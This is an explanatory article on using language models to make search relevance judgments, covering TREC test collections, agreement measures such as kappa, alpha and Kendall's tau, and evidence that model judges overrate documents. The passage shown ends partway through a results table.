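# Overconfidence and limited contextual understanding in language models that judge search relevance

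## How relevance is judged and how judges are compared

Information retrieval is the study of systems, chiefly web search engines, that find documents in answer to a query. To compare two systems, researchers need to know which documents each should have returned, so someone has to look at documents and decide how relevant each one is to the query. These decisions are called relevance judgments. From the 1960s until about 2023, people made nearly all of them. Large language models now make many, because they are cheap and fast. A person who makes these judgments is called an assessor, and a language model prompted to make them is called a relevance judge.

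Language models that judge relevance often rank search systems in nearly the same order as human assessors do, but disagree with them about many individual documents. The models tend to grade too high and are often very confident in wrong grades. They also tend to rely on the query's words alone, without considering what the searcher wanted. How serious these problems look depends heavily on the measure of agreement used.

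### Test collections

Search systems are typically tested with a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of information needs, and a record of which documents are relevant to each need. The design goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's indexing experiments at Cranfield in the 1960s. Its best-known use is in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024), who works at NIST, describes the procedure in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. A TREC information need, called a topic, traditionally describes what the searcher wants in more detail than a query of a few words would.

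Nobody can read millions of documents for every topic, so TREC uses pooling. Research groups run their systems on the topics and submit ranked lists, called runs. The organisers merge the top results of every run into one pool per topic. Assessors read the pool, and the scoring treats everything outside it as not relevant. This is reliable only if the runs are varied enough, because assessors never see a relevant document that every system missed. Traditionally, the person who created the topic also judges its pool, and so knows what was wanted. Soboroff reports that six contractors typically work on a TREC task for two to four weeks, after training and under supervision.

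Much of the research on relevance judges uses the TREC Deep Learning collections (TREC DL). Unlike in the arrangement just described, their queries came from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so the assessors were judging strangers' queries. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the first collection, which holds 8.8 million passages, each a short extract from a web page. From 200 test queries, NIST chose 52 on which the submitted runs had done neither perfectly nor very badly. Assessors judged the top ten results of every run, then another 100 passages chosen by HiCAL, a program that learns from the judgments made so far and proposes the unjudged passage that looks most likely to be relevant. They continued judging topics for which they kept finding relevant passages. NIST then dropped topics with fewer than three relevant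 passages. It also dropped topics where more than 60% of the judged passages were relevant, because many more probably remained unfound. That left 43 topics and 9,260 judgments, about 215 per topic. The following year's collection has 54 topics and 11,386 judgments on the same scale, according to *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021).

### Grades from 0 to 3

TREC DL assessors gave each passage one of four grades. The table illustrates these grades with passages for the query "when was the salvation army founded", from the 2019 collection. Two of the passages and their official grades come from *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), and the two middle passages are invented.

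| Grade | Meaning | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | Dedicated to the query, with the exact answer | William Booth, a former Methodist minister, founded the Army in London's East End in 1865 (real) |
| 2, highly relevant | Some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | A long life of Booth that mentions the 1865 founding in passing (invented) |
| 1, related | Seems related to the query but does not answer it | An account of the Army's charity shops today (invented) |
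| 0, irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | The name "The Salvation Army" came into use in 1878, along with a quasi-military command structure (real) |

The passage in the last row is about the right organisation and even contains a date from its early history. Under the written definitions, a reader could defend a 1, but the assessor gave it 0. Assessors can also be generous. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", one gave a 3 to a passage about the colours and stripes of the Thai flag. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reports this case and describes the grade as unwarranted. Everyone measures relevance judges against human grades, but each grade is one person's reading of a short scale.

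Some measures treat relevance as yes or no. For these, TREC DL counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant and grades 0 and 1 as not relevant. Wrongly raising a passage from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't affect these measures, but raising it from 1 to 2 does. In the 2019 collection, 27% of the judged passages are relevant by this rule, and well over half of all the judged passages have grade 0.

### Scoring a ranking with nDCG

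Once the passages have grades, a formula turns each run into a number. The main one for TREC DL is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. It rewards a system for high-graded passages and rewards it more when they stand near the top. Each passage contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its position *i*:

DCG = sum of grade(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

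Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. In the following example, a system ranks the only four judged passages for a topic.

| Position | Grade | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

The contributions add up to 3.93. The ideal order, 3, 2, 1, 0, would give 3.00 + 1.26 + 0.50 + 0.00 = 4.76, so nDCG@4 is 3.93 / 4.76, or 0.83. A run's overall score is its average nDCG@4 over all topics.

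A passage graded 1 adds to the score here, although the yes-or-no measures give it no credit. The score depends as much on the judge as on the system. If a more lenient judge had given the second passage a 2, the same ranking would have scored 0.91.

### Agreement on single documents: kappa and alpha

Two judges can be compared by how often they give the same label, but a poor judge can score well on this measure because irrelevant passages are so common. If 70% of a pool is not relevant, a judge who labels every passage not relevant agrees with the assessor 70% of the time.

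Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ, given how often each judge uses each label:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose an assessor and a relevance judge both label 100 passages.

| | Assessor: relevant | Assessor: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: relevant** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Model: not relevant** | 5 | 55 | 60 |
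| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 55 = 80 passages, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose "relevant" 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of the time and "not relevant" 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57. The judge who rejects everything gets a kappa of 0. The table also shows that the model wrongly accepts 15 passages and wrongly rejects 5. Kappa does not capture the direction of these errors, so a judge that tends to accept too many passages can have the same kappa as one that tends to reject too many.

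On a four-grade scale, plain kappa has a further weakness. It counts a 3 against a 2 as a disagreement of the same size as a 3 against a 0. Many studies therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Ordinal alpha weights each disagreement by the distance between the two grades, measured by how many judgments in the data fall between them. A three-grade disagreement therefore lowers alpha much more than a one-grade disagreement. Alpha also handles more than two judges and missing labels. For yes-or-no labels from two judges, it is usually close to kappa, and for the table above it is 0.56. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and both can fall below 0.

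### Agreement on systems: Kendall's tau

Most people who build test collections care less about single passages than about which search system is best. For that they score every run twice, once with each judge's grades, and compare the two orderings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of systems and checks whether both orderings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

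Suppose assessors' grades rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, and a model's grades rank them B, A, C, E, D. The order is the same for eight of the ten pairs of systems and reversed for two (A–B and D–E), so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Tau can make agreement sound lower than it is. With no ties, the share of pairs that have swapped order is (1 − τ) / 2, so a tau of 0.6 means that 20% of pairs have swapped, 0.8 means 10%, and 0.9 means 5%. The 36 runs that Upadhyay and colleagues rescored for TREC DL 2019 form 630 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 there would mean that about 32 pairs had swapped.

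Whether those 32 matter depends on where they fall. Craswell and colleagues warn that tau can mislead with TREC runs, because a batch usually contains some very good systems and some very poor ones, and any sensible set of judgments separates them. For example, a judge might perfectly separate five strong systems from five weak ones but order the systems within each group at random. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one strong and one weak system and are always ordered correctly, and about half of the other 20 are correct by chance. Tau then averages 0.56, even though the judge cannot tell comparable systems apart. Craswell and colleagues therefore also report the largest number of places that any single run falls.

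*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) suggests 0.9 as the minimum for a good tau, based on agreement between human judges. When a second, independent group of people rejudged the documents of an early TREC task, the system rankings based on the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.8956, although kappa between the two sets was only 0.52.

Two groups of people can disagree about a fair number of documents and still rank systems almost identically. A run's score is an average over many documents and dozens of topics, so disagreements that affect all systems alike largely cancel out, though those that favour a particular kind of system do not. Agreement can therefore be moderate on documents (kappa) and high on system rankings (tau), whether the judges are people or models, so neither measure can replace the other.

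### What a relevance judge does

A relevance judge is a general-purpose language model plus a prompt. The most common prompt in this research is UMBRELA ("UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor"), which Upadhyay and colleagues published in 2024 as an open reproduction of a method Microsoft developed for Bing. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no worked examples and with the randomness setting at zero, so that repeated runs should give much the same grades.

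The prompt begins with the task of scoring a passage for a query from 0 to 3, and defines the four grades in nearly the same words NIST's assessors were given. A paragraph labeled as an important instruction then restates the grades. A list of steps follows the query and the passage: consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the content matches a likely intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, then weigh these aspects and decide on a final score. The prompt ends with an instruction to print only the score, without reasoning, so nobody can tell from the output whether the model followed the steps.

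The prompt differs from the assessors' instructions in two ways. It mentions trustworthiness, which NIST's scale does not, and it grades passages by how closely they stick to the topic rather than how well they answer the query. Its top grade, 3, is for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic". A passage entirely about the Salvation Army that omits the founding date could meet that definition of a 3 but not the official one. Later researchers have nonetheless used the prompt unchanged with other models, as in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025).

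A language model produces text in units called tokens and assigns a probability to each token it might print. The grade is a digit printed as a token, so researchers can read that token's probability as the model's confidence in its grade.

UMBRELA is a pointwise judge, meaning that the model sees one passage per call and grades it without comparing it with others. A pool of 215 passages therefore takes 215 calls.

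A pairwise judge sees two passages for the same query and picks the more relevant one. Models tend to prefer a passage because of its position in the prompt, so researchers usually run each pair in both orders. Judging every pair of the same 215 passages this way would take 46,010 calls, two for each of 23,005 pairs. Sorting algorithms normally need far fewer comparisons, but they assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that models' preferences do not reliably behave that way. In practice, researchers judge only a sample of the pairs. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable by their human grades, then draw 20 pairs from each combination of two classes. When the model's choice flips with the order of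 presentation, they record a tie.

In listwise judging, the model sees many passages at once and either grades or ranks them. Agichtein and colleagues give a model up to 100 numbered passages in one request and have it grade each one, which yields ordinary relevance judgments. In *Likert or Not* (2025), as in most research on ranking, the model instead orders the passages by relevance without grading them. Researchers have generally held that this method ranks passages better than pointwise scoring does. *Likert or Not* found that much of the advantage disappears when the pointwise judge uses a finer scale, and that for many combinations of model and dataset the remaining gap was not statistically significant. A four-grade scale produces many ties, which may partly explain why a finer one helps.

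### Why models took over the work

Language models are used as relevance judges mostly because they save money and time. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, report that one TREC task of the late 1990s, with 50 topics and more than 86,000 pooled documents, took assessors over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. That is roughly half a minute per document and $174 per thousand documents. Agichtein and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a listwise judge, with 16 human-labelled examples in the prompt. It took a few seconds per topic and cost between $0.53 and $2.31 per thousand judgments at October 2026 prices. Even compared with the higher figure, the human judgments cost about 75 times as much, before adjusting for inflation.

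Faggioli and colleagues wrote in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when judging by people alone was still the norm. Their paper is now mainly of historical interest, but the scale they drew up remains a handy way to place later experiments. It has four stretches:

- **Human judgment.** People decide everything, with at most simple aids such as highlighted search terms.
- **AI assistance.** People still judge, but a model helps, for instance by summarising the document.
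- **Human verification.** A model proposes a judgment and a person accepts or rejects it, or two models judge and a person picks the better answer.
- **Fully automated.** The model judges alone.

At the time, they considered it unknown whether language models could give graded judgments, and they treated fully automated judging as a future possibility.

Microsoft's Bing moved some of its production labelling to models. At TREC 2024, in a track on systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them, the language-model judge UMBRELA graded pools for 301 topics. Human assessors worked on 86 of those topics, 59 of them with the model's help, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). The track now also has a task that compares automatic judgments with human ones. Five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic judgments in 2025, according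 to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

The organisers of another 2025 track, on predicting which of many language models can best answer a given question, had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST instead supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each model's answer by comparing it with the reference.

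## Agreement on single documents and agreement on system rankings

The case for using language models as relevance judges mixes two claims, that a model gives documents much the same grades as people do and that its grades rank search systems in much the same order as people's grades would. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger, and for many purposes that claim is enough. A researcher who only wants to know which of 40 systems works best can tolerate some wrong grades. But a company that trains its search engine on the grades needs each one to be right, as does anyone trying to find out why a system failed on a particular query.

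### Even and uneven errors

Grading errors don't change a ranking of systems if they affect all the systems equally. Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, each return 100 passages over ten topics, with no passage in common. A system's score is the share of its passages that the judge accepts as relevant. The assessors accept 60 passages from X, 50 from Y and 40 from Z.

Two hypothetical relevance judges each accept every passage that the assessors accepted and wrongly accept 75 of the other 150. One accepts half of each system's irrelevant passages. The other tends to accept any passage that repeats the query's words, and Z returns many of those.

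| | Assessors | Judge with even errors | Judge with uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Y | 50 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 50 + 15 = 65 |
| Z | 40 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| Kappa with assessors | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tau with assessors' ranking | | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Each judge agrees with the assessors on 225 of the 300 passages. The judge with even errors ranks the systems correctly, but the judge with uneven errors puts the worst system first.

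The same point holds more generally. If a judge accepts a share *a* of the relevant passages and a share *b* of the irrelevant ones, then a system whose true share of relevant passages is *p* gets the score

*b* + (*a* − *b*) × *p*

As long as *a* is larger than *b* and both are the same for every system, a better system always gets a higher score. But the gaps between systems shrink by the factor *a* − *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, as in the example, the ten-point gap between X and Y becomes a five-point gap, which chance can more easily reverse when there are few topics. If *a* and *b* differ from system to system, a better system can get a lower score.

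Judges with similarly low agreement on single documents can rank systems very differently. Agichtein and colleagues tested some crude judges that use no language model to grade. One sorts a topic's passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's, then assigns grades in the usual proportions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. On TREC DL 2019, this judge's alpha with the assessors was only 0.38, but its ranking of the official runs had a tau of 0.87. A simple classifier that relies on features such as word matches had a slightly lower alpha, 0.31, but a tau of only 0.03. A third judge sorts passages by BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the query words it contains. It gave its best grades to the passages that word-matching systems retrieve, and its tau was −0.56, so it put 78% of the pairs of runs in the wrong order.

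A judge with a low alpha can therefore still rank systems well. A judge's tau on one set of systems may not hold for another set, because the systems may differ in the respect that the judge gets wrong.

### How much people disagree with each other

A fair test of a model is whether it agrees with an assessor about as well as a second person would. Faggioli and colleagues use two older results as their human benchmark, a kappa of 0.52 between two sets of human labels and a tau of 0.90 between system rankings. Ellen Voorhees of NIST reported the tau in a study of variation in relevance judgments, which scored runs by mean average precision, a measure that rewards a system for placing relevant documents above irrelevant ones throughout its list. Faggioli and colleagues also cite Voorhees for the view that disagreements between people usually do not affect an evaluation unless they have a systematic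 cause.

*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a much newer dataset, shows human disagreement in more detail. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judged the court's own regulations against 46 queries, most of them based on frequent searches by its users. The auditors had helped to curate these documents and knew them well. Working independently, they graded each document as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2), without being told what the searcher had in mind.

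For 54% of the 812 query-document pairs, every expert who judged the pair gave the same grade. For another 28%, the grades differed by one step. For the remaining 18%, at least one expert called the document irrelevant and at least one called it relevant. Most of the unanimous grades (360 of 437) were "irrelevant".

Many of the disagreements were about what the query meant. One query was "regimento interno", or rules of procedure. The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both. One expert might reasonably accept all of these documents, another might accept only the court's rules and give the amendments a 1, and a third might reject everything about the institute.

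Fernandes and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 grade the same pairs. Each model used two prompts, one asking for only a grade and one asking for a short justification first, but the choice of prompt made almost no difference. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between two experts and from 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and the human judgments, so the highest agreement with a model was below the lowest agreement between experts.

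Ambiguous queries do not explain all of this gap. Of the 360 pairs that the experts unanimously called irrelevant, the models agreed on only 48% to 77%. The models mostly erred by grading too high, and their grades exceeded the experts' average by 0.08 to 0.52 points on the two-point scale.

The models agreed with the experts much more closely on system rankings. Fernandes and colleagues scored 15 retrieval systems with each set of grades and compared the resulting rankings with a reference based on the four experts' averaged grades. Tau was often above 0.90 for both nDCG@10 and mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first relevant document. A model's ranking was often closer to the reference than a single expert's was, even though the reference included that expert's grades. DeepSeek's grades were the least inflated, but Sabiazinho-4, which overrated much more, often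 ranked the systems better. This would be expected if Sabiazinho-4's inflated grades raised all the systems' scores about equally.

This result is weaker than it looks, partly because eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, so the models had few really different systems to compare. The rankings were also less reliable for precision and recall in the top ten, which count relevant documents and ignore their order. Even with human grades, all 15 systems had precision between 0.14 and 0.19, so small errors may have been enough to reorder them.

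### The argument for replacing assessors

Early experiments showed the same contrast between labels and rankings. In February 2023 Faggioli and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 regrade the 10,828 judged passages of TREC DL 2021, at about one cent per passage. With grades reduced to yes or no, its kappa with the assessors was 0.26, half the human benchmark. Unlike most later judges, it was too strict, rejecting 1,994 of the 3,427 passages that the assessors had counted as relevant. Yet when Faggioli and colleagues rescored the 63 submitted runs with its grades, the resulting nDCG@10 ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the ranking from human grades, and the same run came first in both.

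Faggioli and colleagues objected to replacing human judges with models, mainly because search systems serve people, so a measure of their quality has to rest on people's judgments. A model's judgments might differ systematically from those of real users, and a high correlation on one batch of runs would not reveal the difference.

In late 2024, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* reached a different conclusion from similar numbers. The study was part of the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems find passages and write answers from them. The organisers took fresh queries from Bing's logs and released them only a few weeks before the deadline, which removed the common worry that the model had been trained on the human labels. NIST assessors judged the pools for 27 topics without help from a model, and UMBRELA, running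 on GPT-4o, graded the same pools.

Across 77 runs from 19 teams, tau between the two rankings was 0.89 for nDCG over the top 20 results and 0.94 for nDCG over the top 100. The study concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". It also tested two methods in which the model filtered the pool before people judged it. Neither noticeably raised the correlation, so the extra human work seemed to bring no obvious benefit.

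Agreement on single passages was much weaker. The assessors graded an average of 172 passages per topic as irrelevant, and UMBRELA only 108. Of the passages that UMBRELA graded 3 (perfectly relevant), the assessors gave 384 a grade of 2 and only 263 a grade of 3.

Agreement was also much looser on single topics. When the researchers ranked the runs separately for each topic and averaged the results, tau for the top 20 results fell from 0.89 to 0.55. The model's errors did favour some runs over others on any one topic, but most of this bias cancelled out over 27 topics. Less of it cancelled out with fewer topics, and tau averaged 0.77 for random sets of nine. The claim about replacement therefore applies to averages over a whole test collection, and the model's judgments are a much poorer guide to how a system did on one particular query.

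In at least one disagreement, the researchers sided with UMBRELA over the human assessor. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", the assessor gave the top grade to a document about cancer in people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage, while UMBRELA graded it irrelevant. The researchers had no budget for a second assessor on the same topics, so they could not say how much of the disagreement between model and assessor was ordinary variation among people.

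### Telling the best systems apart

Most researchers who use a test collection want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so they need a judge that can rank strong systems correctly against each other as well as tell them from weak ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, obtained the TREC 2024 data and recalculated tau for the runs that did best by human grades. Tau was still about 0.84 among the top 60 of 75 runs, but it was 0.51 among the top 20, where UMBRELA's grades and human grades ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. The run that ranked first by UMBRELA's grades was fifth by human grades, and the run that ranked first by human grades was sixth by UMBRELA's.

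Nobody measured how well two people would have agreed on the same 20 runs, so it is hard to say how damaging this is. The human benchmark of 0.90 comes from complete batches of runs, including weak ones. Agreement among people would probably also drop if the comparison covered only the best systems, because those systems have similar scores. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that, with 27 topics, chance alone could account for some of the swaps. They argue that those who want to replace assessors bear the burden of proof, especially when later researchers will reuse the collection to claim progress.

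One run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades but 28th by human grades, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. A University of Waterloo team built the run to exploit automatic judging. They pooled the top results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge the passages, and ranked them mainly by its judgments. This is the most serious kind of uneven error, because the judge favours systems that rank passages the way it grades them. Agreement on the top systems fell further when Clarke and Dietz simulated a track in which every system used UMBRELA for its final ranking.

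### Significant differences between systems

Researchers rarely compare two systems by the order of their scores alone. They also run a significance test to check whether the difference is larger than chance variation across topics would readily produce. A model's grades could put systems in nearly the right order and still make too many differences appear statistically significant.

In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined this on the five TREC DL collections. Each year, NIST assessors judged only some of the test queries, and another research group later had GPT-4 label the rest. Otero and colleagues scored every run twice, once on the human-labelled queries and once on the GPT-4-labelled ones. For each pair of runs, they then tested both sets of scores for a significant difference at the 5% level. They treated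 the human result as correct, so they counted a difference as false if it was significant only with the GPT-4 labels.

The table gives their results for nDCG. The top-weighted tau penalises swaps near the top of the ranking more heavily. The last two columns show how many of the pairs that did not differ significantly by human labels differed significantly by GPT-4's labels.

| Collection | Tau | Top-weighted tau | False differences, all topics | False differences, equal numbers of topics |
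|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 67% | 42% |
| DL 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 54% | 37% |
| DL 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 72% | 36% |
| DL 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 74% | 45% |
| DL 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 94% | 67% |

The first column of percentages exaggerates the problem. GPT-4 labelled far more topics than people did, for example 618 against 82 in 2023, and a test on more topics detects smaller differences. Otero and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random samples of GPT-4's topics, each the same size as the human set. The share of false differences fell to between 36% and 67%. The smaller samples also missed 6% to 17% of the differences that were significant with the human labels.

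Even these figures are hard to interpret. Finding no significant difference does not show that two systems are equally good, particularly with only 43 topics, so some of the "false" differences may be real ones that the test on human labels was too weak to detect. The two sets of labels also cover different topics. Two sets of human-labelled topics would disagree to some extent as well, but the experiment did not measure how much. Still, if the systems in these pairs were truly equal and the labels favoured none of them, only about 5% of the pairs should come out significant. The rest must reflect either real differences or labels that favour certain systems, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

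Faggioli and colleagues had human and GPT-3.5 labels for the same topics, and there the effect was the opposite. On nDCG@10, 74% of the pairs of runs differed significantly by human grades and 69% by GPT-3.5's. Evenly spread errors would lower the share of significant differences, because they shrink the gaps between systems.

Language-model judges make it affordable to label hundreds of topics instead of dozens. This is still risky in practice, because adding topics reduces chance variation but not a judge's bias toward certain systems. With enough topics, even a slight bias becomes statistically significant.

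### Results from 2025 and 2026

The TREC 2025 RAG track set a harder task, because its queries are short paragraphs that ask for several things at once. One asks about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about changes in equipment and training. The organisers broke each query into subtopics, and the assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 mainly by how many subtopics they covered. A passage gets a 2 for covering one subtopic, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more.

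Model judges agreed poorly with human assessors on this scale. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, the best entry in the judging task gave the same grade as the assessors to 34% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.21. This entry used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had the list of subtopics. An entry that used GPT-5 agreed on 29%, with a kappa of 0.10. Two others agreed on 32%, with a kappa of about 0, which is no better than chance.

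The grading scale accounts for part of the disagreement. If a judge finds one subtopic in a passage where the assessor found two, the grade is wrong, and unweighted kappa treats that like any other error. In their prompt, the organisers also told models to deduct a point or two for unrelated material, a rule that does not appear in the description of the assessors' scale. The overview does not report how well two people agreed on these passages, so the 34% cannot be compared with a human figure.

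Replacing the assessors' grades with model grades left the ranking of systems almost unchanged. The organisers scored the 46 retrieval runs using the combined grades of several models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS. A combined entry they submitted to the judging task had matched only 27% of the assessors' grades. Yet the human and automatic rankings have a Kendall's tau of about 0.92, calculated from the overview's nDCG scores for each run over the top 30 results and 22 queries, and only 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs changed order.

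Eleven of those 41 swaps were among the ten best runs, where tau was 0.51. Among the best 20, tau was 0.81, compared with the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found for the year before. Human and automatic grades put the same two runs first and second. Most of the swaps in the top ten involved the runs ranked fourth to ninth by human grades, whose scores spanned only 0.013. With 22 queries, a second group of assessors might well have reordered these runs too.

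For a current frontier model, the best evidence comes from Agichtein and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on seven TREC collections. Sonnet had the official grade definitions, the usual share of each grade and some labelled examples from other topics, but no human labels for the topic it was judging. When Sonnet worked as a listwise judge, its alpha with the assessors ranged from 0.48 on Robust04, where relevant documents are rare, to 0.68 on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical research articles. Adding a few human labels for the topic raised its agreement on most collections.

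They also ran Sonnet as a pointwise judge, with these results on the first three TREC DL collections:

| | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha with assessors | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Same grade as the assessor | 57% | 64% | 51% |
| Two or three grades off | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Tau for the official runs | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The collection with the lowest alpha has the highest tau, and the one with the highest alpha has the lowest tau. How well a judge grades passages is evidently a poor guide to how well it will rank a particular batch of runs.

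DL 2021 is also the collection that Faggioli and colleagues regraded with GPT-3.5, so the results can be compared across three and a half years of progress. With grades reduced to yes or no, kappa nearly doubled, from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.51 for Sonnet 5.5. That is close to the human benchmark of 0.52, although the benchmark comes from a different and much older collection. Tau rose only from 0.86 to 0.90. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 5.5, because the human grades had been public for years when Anthropic trained it, and its training data may have included some of them. GPT-3.5's training data ended before the collection was released.

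Automatic methods are less reliable at ranking the best systems. Agichtein and colleagues found that, for every automatic method they compared, tau was lower on the ten runs that did best by NIST's grades, and varied from year to year. In their own method, Claude Opus 5.5 writes short programs that do the grading. The method's tau was between 0.87 and 0.91 over all the runs of a year, but for the ten best runs it was 0.73 in 2019, 0.47 in 2020, 0.86 in 2021 and 0.24 in 2022. Human labels helped but did not solve the problem, as three methods that had 16 human labels for every topic reached between 0.51 and 0.69 on the 2022 runs. Agichtein and colleagues conclude that their programs' grades are suited to comparing systems of different quality, but that ranking the strongest systems automatically needs more work.

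## Overrating: relevance grades that are too high

A relevance judge overrates a document when it gives the document a higher grade than the human assessor did. Most of the relevance judges that researchers have tested overrate documents more often than they underrate them, so their judgments make a collection seem to contain more relevant documents than it does.

Overrating is different from overconfidence, which is certainty that exceeds the share of judgments that are correct. Suppose assessors accept 30 of 100 passages as relevant, and two hypothetical judges label the same passages. The first accepts all 30, plus 20 that the assessors rejected, and attaches 80% certainty to each label. Since 80 of its 100 labels are right, its certainty matches its accuracy, but it overrates. The second wrongly accepts 10 passages and wrongly rejects 10, so it also gets 80 labels right. It accepts 30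 passages in total, as the assessors did, so it neither overrates nor underrates overall. But it attaches 99% certainty to every label, which makes it overconfident. A stricter threshold might correct the first judge's overrating, but it would only replace some of the second judge's wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

### Overrate ratio and mean bias

Yu and colleagues use two measures. The overrate ratio is the share of documents that the model grades higher than the assessor did. The mean bias is the average of the model's grade minus the assessor's grade. Here are ten invented passages:

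| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model grades four passages too high and one too low, so the overrate ratio is 40%. The differences add up to +4, which gives a mean bias of +0.4. If only grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, passages 4 and 7 are still too high and passage 9 is too low, so the overrate ratio drops to 20% and the mean bias to +0.1. On a yes-or-no scale every error is the same size, so the mean bias is the overrated share minus the underrated share.

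The overrate ratio ignores the size of errors, and the mean bias lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Both also depend on the mix of passages, because a judge cannot underrate a passage whose correct grade is 0. Benescu and de Jong (2026) report in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* that the assessors' average grade in TREC DL 2019 was 0.79. A judge that picked among the four grades at random would average 1.5, so its mean bias would be +0.71 even with no preference for higher grades. We should therefore expect some overrating from any inaccurate judge when most passages in a collection are irrelevant.

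### Small open models

Yu and colleagues tested four models whose weights are public: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Google's Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Each model judged passages from TREC DL 2019 and 2020 with variants of the UMBRELA prompt, once as relevant or non-relevant and once on the four-grade scale.

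| | Yes or no: too high | Yes or no: too low | Yes or no: mean bias | Four grades: too high | Four grades: too low | Four grades: mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DL 2019** | | | | | | |
| Gemma | 38% | 4% | +0.34 | 62% | 8% | +0.74 |
| Llama | 19% | 11% | +0.08 | 50% | 12% | +0.56 |
| Mistral | 22% | 7% | +0.14 | 54% | 10% | +0.56 |
| Qwen | 21% | 6% | +0.15 | 47% | 10% | +0.46 |
| **DL 2020** | | | | | | |
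| Gemma | 45% | 2% | +0.43 | 67% | 5% | +0.90 |
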